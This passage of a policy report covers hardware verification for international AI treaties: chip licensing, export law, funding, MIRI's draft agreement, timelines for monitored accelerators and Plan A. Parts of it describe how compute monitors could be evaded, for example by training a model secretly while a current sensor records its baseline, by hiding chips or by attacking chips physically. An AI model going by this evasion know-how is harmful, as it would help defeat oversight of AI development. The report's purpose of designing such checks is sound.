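Licenses raise the problem of abuse most directly, since whoever issues them can switch off the chips of a competitor or critic. Aarne and Petrie would let any one of several major states issue a valid license. With five such states, a country's chips would stop only if all five refused. But this protection also weakens enforcement, because a country that had broken the agreement could keep its chips running if just one of the five licensed them.

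Aarne and Petrie add that governments convinced of AI's dangers will impose controls anyway, and that flexHEG would make those controls more private and more international. This argument may persuade someone choosing between flexHEG and harsher controls, but it will not persuade someone who thinks AI needs no such controls.

### What US export law allows

American and Chinese engineers could legally work on a shared design if they did so in public. The US Export Administration Regulations generally do not cover unclassified technology or software that anyone can obtain and pass on without restriction, such as RTL on a public website. Published encryption code is also exempt, though the publisher of an unusual encryption method has to notify the government.

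Chips made from published files get no such exemption. An accelerator fast enough to need an export license needs one even if its RTL is public. Private help can also require a license, so an American engineer who is free to post a layout online might need a license to advise a Chinese factory on manufacturing it. The parts of a monitor that designers most want to keep confidential, such as the layout of its tamper sensors, are therefore the hardest to develop jointly.

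Congress could also narrow the exemption. In October 2023 members of both parties, including Michael McCaul and Mark Warner, urged the Biden administration to act against China's use of RISC-V, the open instruction set. They feared American contributors were helping China escape its dependence on US chip technology. One proposal would have required Americans to get an export license before working with Chinese organizations on RISC-V. Calista Redmond, then head of RISC-V International, compared RISC-V to shared standards such as Ethernet and USB, and warned that restrictions would cut companies off from a global market. In April 2024 the Commerce Department told lawmakers it was reviewing the risks but had to avoid harming American companies in international standards groups.

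RISC-V International had prepared for such a dispute by moving its legal home from Delaware to Switzerland. It announced in 2019 that it would leave the United States, and it incorporated in Switzerland in March 2020. It had faced no restrictions until then, but its members worried about political disruption.

The move makes it harder for Washington to order the organization to expel its Chinese members. The American members remain subject to US law, however, so a license requirement could still split the engineers into two groups. China would keep the specifications already published and could develop its own version. Separate versions would be a nuisance for an instruction set but much worse for a treaty monitor, because the two sides would no longer have the same design to inspect.

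### Paying for the work and hosting it

In an essay published by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, one of the flexHEG researchers recommends an open research program costing around $30 million over three years. The program would aim to produce a flexHEG prototype that works in a realistic setting (readiness level 5 or 6) and open specifications that chipmakers can follow.

IFP prefers a single program to scattered academic grants, which it expects to produce slow work with little relevance to the newest hardware. One model is DARPA, the US defense research agency, which funds competing teams and so could test more designs at once. Another is a focused research organization, a temporary nonprofit that puts all its engineers on one goal and might move faster.

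| Option | Contribution | Weakness as host of a treaty design |
|---|---|---|
| IFP's program | A prototype and open specifications for about $30 million | China may distrust a design that the US paid for |
| ARIA | The original flexHEG concept and a three-part study | A British agency, and Britain is a US ally |
| Multinational consortium | A design that rivals have developed or reviewed together | Slow decisions, and private work may need export licenses |

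The budget is about seven times the flexHEG grants recommended in 2024 and falls within Petrie and Aarne's estimate for a working system. It would not pay for factory inspectors or a permanent organization to maintain the design.

In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) expects commercial demand to support much of the work, because companies could sell more if they could prove what their AI systems do. IFP thinks the market is unlikely to build the hardware in time. The record so far fits IFP's view better. Companies paid for OpenTitan and Caliptra because their own products needed them, but nobody yet sells a tamper-responsive enclosure for AI accelerators. Harack would start by using existing confidential computing for commercial audits, but would not use it for state secrets.

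A sensible division of labor would be for national agencies to fund competing prototypes and for a consortium in a neutral country to take over the one that rival states accept. But if the consortium joins only after the design is finished, those states may ask to start again.

### What MIRI's draft agreement requires of chips

In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Cankaya also works, proposed a much stricter agreement than the ones Aarne and Petrie have in mind. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* calls for a coalition led by the US and China to halt progress toward AI that outperforms humans at every mental task, possibly for decades.

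The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, which is a hundredth of the reporting threshold in the revoked US executive order. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring.

To enforce this, the coalition would locate existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory, and forbid anyone to keep more than about 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost roughly $500,000 in 2025. At peak speed, they would take less than four days to reach the lower limit, above which training needs approval, and a year to reach the upper limit, above which it is banned. An owner could therefore break the approval rule with a permitted cluster, but could not quickly train a banned model.

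At first, inspectors would have continuing physical access to the monitored chips, mainly to check whether the chips were training new models or running existing ones. Meanwhile, the coalition would develop tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips, which would allow more uses with fewer intrusive visits. A monitor like flexHEG would make the agreement easier to tolerate, but it could begin without one.

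Its governing council would start with only the US and China and add other powerful states as needed. Decisions would be simpler than in the nine-state example, but either country could presumably block anything, and every other country would join under rules it had not written. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

### The diplomacy of 2026

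Governments discussed AI risks more seriously in 2026, but none of the year's main initiatives mentions hardware verification in its published terms.

In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement dated July 28, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The signatories include Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The statement does not use the word "verification" or refer to chips, but others interpreted it as a call for verification. Fortune (2026) reported that the laboratories wanted neutral, government-backed guidance that could confirm a slowdown was happening, and that some experts suggested a deal like nuclear arms control. Amodo presented its monitoring hardware as a way to meet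 the request, and asked governments and companies which claims they most want to check.

The US and China agreed to talk during President Xi Jinping's visit to the United States in September. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round due in November. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". An incident channel could help a future agreement by giving the parties somewhere to discuss a broken seal or a missing chip before accusing each other of cheating, but it relies on each side reporting honestly.

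On September 29, six companies, including Nvidia, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: internal controls on models, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and concerns how American companies manage their models. Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The outside auditors could buy verification hardware if they wanted evidence independent of the companies' own records.

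Britain wants an international agreement, the Manchester Compact, during its G20 presidency in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four aims: human control of AI, openness about risks, checks by independent experts, and public benefit. Verification hardware would fit best under the expert checks. The UK AI Security Institute is due to publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Those standards could require evidence about computing power, but an expert visiting a company and reading its test results would also satisfy the third aim as written.

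## Planning the schedule from design to wide use

If the US and China agreed next month to pause AI training, they would have to rely on inspectors, satellites and whatever equipment already exists. David (in Somerville) (2026) argues in *Recent work on AI workload verification* that such a treaty would probably mean shutting data centers down, and that verification tools would let them restart. David is not an expert, but the argument is sound. The closer the tools are to ready, the less disruptive a treaty would be. The tools could be ready in about a year or take most of a decade, depending on the kind of hardware.

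### The published estimates

Petrie and Aarne estimate that a flexHEG monitor built into new accelerators would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace unmonitored chips in frontier AI development. They allow 1 to 4 years to add the monitor to all the leading designs, then 2.7 to 3.9 years for the new chips to make the old ones uncompetitive. They call the 1-to-4-year figure a rough estimate because Nvidia does not publish its engineering schedules. Some sources reported that a major change takes three years from design to rollout.

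Ansari cites a report by Aarne and colleagues for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The report estimates that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years for development and that wide deployment would take another 4 years, for a total of 5.5 to 8 years. The two estimates are similar, but they are not independent because Onni Aarne worked on both.

Both also assume that chip companies are already working on the monitor, but none appears to have started. The low end looks optimistic for an open design that rivals have to audit, given that OpenTitan took about seven years to reach production, though a new monitor could reuse parts of OpenTitan.

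Estimates for retrofits are shorter and vaguer. Cankaya's "weeks or months" is a target for installing the equipment once someone has developed it, and nobody has yet tried this across a whole data center. *Introducing Plan A*, a July 2026 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, says the technology to monitor data centers would take one to two years to get ready. Alexander has recommended grants to organizations developing it, so his estimate is not disinterested either.

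### How quickly new chips replace old ones

Suppose the world's AI compute grows by a factor of *g* each year and, from some date, every new chip has a monitor. If the total on that date is 1 unit, it is *g*ᵗ units after *t* years. The old chips, if they all still work, supply 1 of those units, so the unmonitored share is 1/*g*ᵗ.

If compute grows 2.3 times a year, this share falls to 43% after one year, 19% after two and 8% after three. It reaches 5% when total compute has grown 20-fold, which takes about 3.6 years (ln 20 ÷ ln 2.3).

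Recent growth has been a little faster. Epoch AI reported on October 29, 2026 that the computing power of chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. The formula requires the growth of all installed compute, not sales. The closest recent figure is the 2.6 times growth in compute capacity reported in Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* gives an average of 3.3 times a year since 2022, but that period includes the surge of 2023.

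| Yearly growth in compute | Half of compute unmonitored after | 5% unmonitored after | 1% unmonitored after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 times (average since 2022) | 7 months | 2.5 years | 3.9 years |
| 2.6 times (latest figure) | 9 months | 3.1 years | 4.8 years |
| 2.3 times | 10 months | 3.6 years | 5.5 years |
| 1.5 times (a slowdown) | 1.7 years | 7.4 years | 11.4 years |

A slowdown is plausible. Petrie and Aarne doubt that growth can continue at this pace after 2030, because AI would start using a substantial share of the world's electricity. Epoch AI sees some evidence that sales growth has slowed further since 2024, but the change is not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between chip generations.

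The effect would be much larger if sales stopped growing. When compute grows 2.6-fold in a year, that year's chips make up 62% of the total. If sales then stayed at that level, existing chips would still supply about a quarter of all compute after five years and 5% after 31 years, though most would wear out long before then. A treaty that limited chip production would slow the spread of monitors and therefore depend more on retrofits.

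The formula also assumes that every new chip has a monitor. Huawei made about 3% of the AI compute shipped in late 2025. If its chips stayed outside the agreement and kept that share, the unmonitored share would take 4.1 years instead of 3.1 to fall to 5%, and would never fall below 3%.

Even if only 5% of compute were unmonitored, that would be a huge amount. The world had about 17.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If that total grew 2.6 times in a year, it would reach roughly 44 million by the end of 2026. If every chip made after that had a monitor, those 44 million would be the unmonitored 5% in early 2030. At peak speed, they could together perform 10²⁶ operations in about 20 minutes.

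Replacement is therefore enough only for rules about the frontier, where a developer with old chips falls behind. Petrie and Aarne's figure of 2.7 to 3.9 years applies to this case. A treaty with a fixed cap on training compute would also have to require that the old chips be registered and either retrofitted or retired.

### Three paths from December 2026

The table adds up the steps for three options. The design times for retrofits and integrated monitors come from the estimates above, and the replacement time assumes growth of 2.6 times a year. The other durations are assumptions, and all dates assume that work starts now and politics causes no delay.

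| | Firmware on existing chips | Retrofit, such as network taps | Integrated open monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design and testing | 6–12 months | 1–2 years | 1–4 years |
| Manufacturing | None | 3–6 months | Included in the redesign |
| Installation or replacement | 1–3 months | 3–12 months | 3.1 years to reach 95% of compute |
| In wide use | July 2027 to March 2028 | June 2028 to June 2030 | January 2031 to January 2034 |
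| Can start now | Code, attack tests | Pilots, attack tests, orders for parts | RTL, enclosure, audit methods |
| Waits on politics | Rivals' acceptance of the vendor's signing key | Access to each other's data centers | A mandate for chipmakers, factory inspections, control of updates |

Firmware is the quickest option because nobody has to manufacture anything. Petrie and Aarne suggest firmware that requires an accelerator's license to be renewed periodically, which auditors would do only after seeing evidence that the owner followed the rules. Location checks are simpler and are the nearest thing in use today. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) describes Nvidia's plan to require them from specialized AI cloud companies outside the US. Nvidia has given no start date, and CSET estimates that the checks are accurate to about 20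 miles at best. A firmware scheme could help against smugglers in 2027, but a state that owns the building can attack the chips physically, and that state would also have to trust Nvidia's signature.

For retrofits, the schedule depends on which cables the verifier wants to tap. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, estimates that taps on the links between a data center and the outside world would add less than 0.01% to its upfront cost, or under $1 million for a $10 billion site. Taps on the much faster links inside would probably have to be phased in. A treaty could begin with the outer taps and add the inner ones later, but its check on training would be weaker until then.

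An integrated monitor takes longest even if the engineering goes well. Nvidia plans to release Feynman, the generation after Rubin, in 2028. If a major change takes three years, a monitor started now would miss Feynman's launch and first appear around the end of 2029. If total compute grows 2.6 times a year, 5% of it would still be unmonitored in early 2033.

Much of the political work can happen at the same time as the engineering. Suppose negotiations take three years and a retrofit takes two. If both start now, the equipment will be ready when the treaty is signed in December 2029. If the engineers start only after the signing, inspectors will have nothing to install until December 2031. Finishing the retrofit earlier would not directly bring the treaty forward, but Harack and colleagues argue that early research makes an agreement more likely by reducing its costs and security risks.

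Choosing who controls updates is the hardest step to do in advance, because the factory loads the approvers' public keys into each monitor. Petrie and Aarne allow for changing the approvers later, since an update could change the rules for accepting later updates. So chipmakers could ship monitors with temporary approvers and hand control to the treaty parties later. But a rival would have to make sure that the temporary approvers had not installed anything hidden before the handover.

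Each year of delay in introducing monitors would leave 2.6 times as many old chips to deal with. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped TPUs with the computing power of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, twice as much as in the quarter before.

### The goal of readiness by 2027

In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEG to be ready for large-scale deployment by 2027. They chose that year because companies planned to build enormous data centers between 2025 and 2030 and might keep using that equipment for AI development afterward.

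The full design will almost certainly miss that goal because it still has no complete working prototype. Amodo and Lucid are testing parts of simpler systems on racks of Nvidia chips. Even if a chipmaker began a redesign today and needed only a year, the first monitored accelerators would arrive at the very end of 2027.

Simple sensors are closer to wide use. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, measured the current flowing to a GPU with a Rogowski coil, a loop that fits around a cable and senses the current without cutting into it. This works without Nvidia's help. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of idling, training and inference, then fitted a model only to the permitted work, idling and inference. The monitor flagged any readings that didn't fit the model, so it needed no examples of cheating.

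The model flagged at least 99.9% of the short stretches of training, including training disguised in five ways. In one disguise, the operator alternated between training and declared inference. A continuous version of the monitor detected all 188 of these episodes, with a median delay of 3 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

That rate would be too high for a large data center. If 100,000 GPUs each gave a false alarm every 8.8 hours, inspectors would receive about 11,000 an hour. They could ignore isolated alarms, since a large training run should set off many sensors at once, but this would need testing.

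The monitor's reliance on a recording of permitted work is a more serious weakness. When Kimpson left idling out of the recording, the monitor flagged almost all idling as suspicious, which an inspector would notice immediately. But if the operator secretly trained a model during the recording, the monitor could learn to classify training as permitted without raising an alarm. Inspectors would therefore have to control the recording themselves. With that safeguard, a current sensor could be useful in 2027 as one of several checks, but it would not measure FLOP or identify a model.

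### The schedule in Plan A

The most detailed timetable for an agreement is in *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), a scenario published on July 9 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The policy it describes, Plan A, is the group's recommendation, not its forecast. In the scenario, the US and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, which delays superintelligence (AI that is smarter than humans in every way) from 2030 to 2040.

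According to *Introducing Plan A*, the two countries would jointly control the supply of new chips, trace the existing ones through sales records, and move them all to licensed data centers that both sides could inspect. Alexander, who contributed writing to the scenario but does not speak for the group, says it expects to find 98.5% of existing chips. The schedule then works as follows:

- Verification equipment takes one to two years to get ready.
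- A country that hid the other 1.5% of its chips would need more than a decade to develop AI that gave it a decisive advantage.
- Within a few decades, training may become so cheap that a few scattered supercomputers would be enough, and verification would no longer work.

Governments would therefore have to begin developing the equipment before they had a deal. If engineers started now, they could finish by the end of 2028. If they waited for the 2029 agreement, the equipment would not arrive until 2030 or 2031, and the two countries would have to shut down data centers or trust each other until then.

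The tracking estimate is harder to accept. Sales records show who bought a chip, but chips change hands and smugglers falsify documents. Finding 98.5% of the chips would require good cooperation from the two governments and from many other countries and companies.

The remaining 1.5% could still exceed a training cap of 10²⁶ operations within days. The estimate of more than a decade applies to a project that must develop superintelligence largely on its own, so it depends on how much training methods improve.

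### Objections to Plan A

The main objection in a discussion of *AI 2040* on the forum LessWrong was about that dependence. One participant argued that researchers will probably discover and publish a method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. Limits on giant data centers would then do little, so the participant also wanted to restrict the publication of AI research.

Another participant replied that about 90% of progress in algorithms depends on having a lot of compute, so a small laboratory would be unlikely to make such a discovery. Plan A is also meant to slow progress in algorithms. One Plan A author added that restrictions on researchers' speech would make it harder for the public to judge AI's risks.

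But Plan A makes all AI research public, so a secret project could use every improvement that the monitored laboratories found. This openness helps countries see what their rivals are doing, but it also shortens the time before hidden chips become dangerous. Whether the tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how well the plan can hold back new algorithms, which is much harder to verify than the location of a chip.

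A participant in the same discussion preferred restricting the supply of chips while letting algorithms improve, and thought this might gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. With fewer new chips, inspectors would have less to count, but old, unmonitored chips would stay important for longer, as the replacement calculation shows.

Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, questions the order of the technical work. Plan A is to verify first that data centers run only approved models, and learn to verify training later. Lui accepts that checking inference is probably easier, but warns against putting most of the money and political effort into it. If inference checks were the only method ready, governments could verify a complete pause in training but not a limit that allowed some training. Many governments would find a pause harder to accept.

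The AI Futures Project has since proposed an easier first step. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) recommends that AI companies regularly report how much compute they use for AI research, safety research and serving customers, and that outside auditors check the reports. Auditors could start with the companies' existing records while engineers develop equipment to check those records. Lifland argues that nearly every proposal for slowing AI, short of switching off the GPUs, needs this information.

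### What could speed up the work or make it too late

AI tools could write much of a monitor's RTL, generate its tests and prove that it has certain properties, which would mainly shorten the redesign. If the redesign took one year instead of four, Petrie and Aarne's upper estimate would fall from 7.9 years to 4.9. Even if the redesign were instant, replacing old chips would still take 2.7 to 3.9 years, and AI can't make a rival government accept an inspector any sooner. Retrofits would benefit more because design and testing make up most of their schedule.

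Every option becomes less effective as training a given model takes less compute. Suppose that better algorithms reduce the compute needed by a factor of three each year. A model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 4 × 10²³ after five years. Sixteen H100s, about the most that MIRI's draft agreement would let anyone keep outside a monitored facility, could perform that many in five months at peak speed. After ten years, a single H100 could train the model in ten days. A more dangerous model might need far more compute at the start, which would give inspectors more time before they faced the same problem.

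If new chip factories outside an agreement came to make 10% of new AI compute, the unmonitored share would never fall below 10%. Ansari warns that the monitors that treaties most need could take about as long to develop and put into wide use as chip manufacturing will stay concentrated enough to control.

AI may also advance too quickly for this schedule. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) asked Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2040*, and the researcher Ege Erdil how likely it was that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%, and Erdil put it at around 20%. If that happened, integrated monitors and the agreement that *AI 2040* places in 2029 would both come too late. Only firmware and perhaps some retrofits could be ready.

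However, Erdil does not expect full automation until about 2040, which would give integrated monitors time to spread. It makes sense to put the most urgent effort into retrofits, since they could be useful under either forecast. Work on an open integrated monitor should begin at the same time, because chipmakers that wait to see whose forecast is right could lose the years they need to build it.
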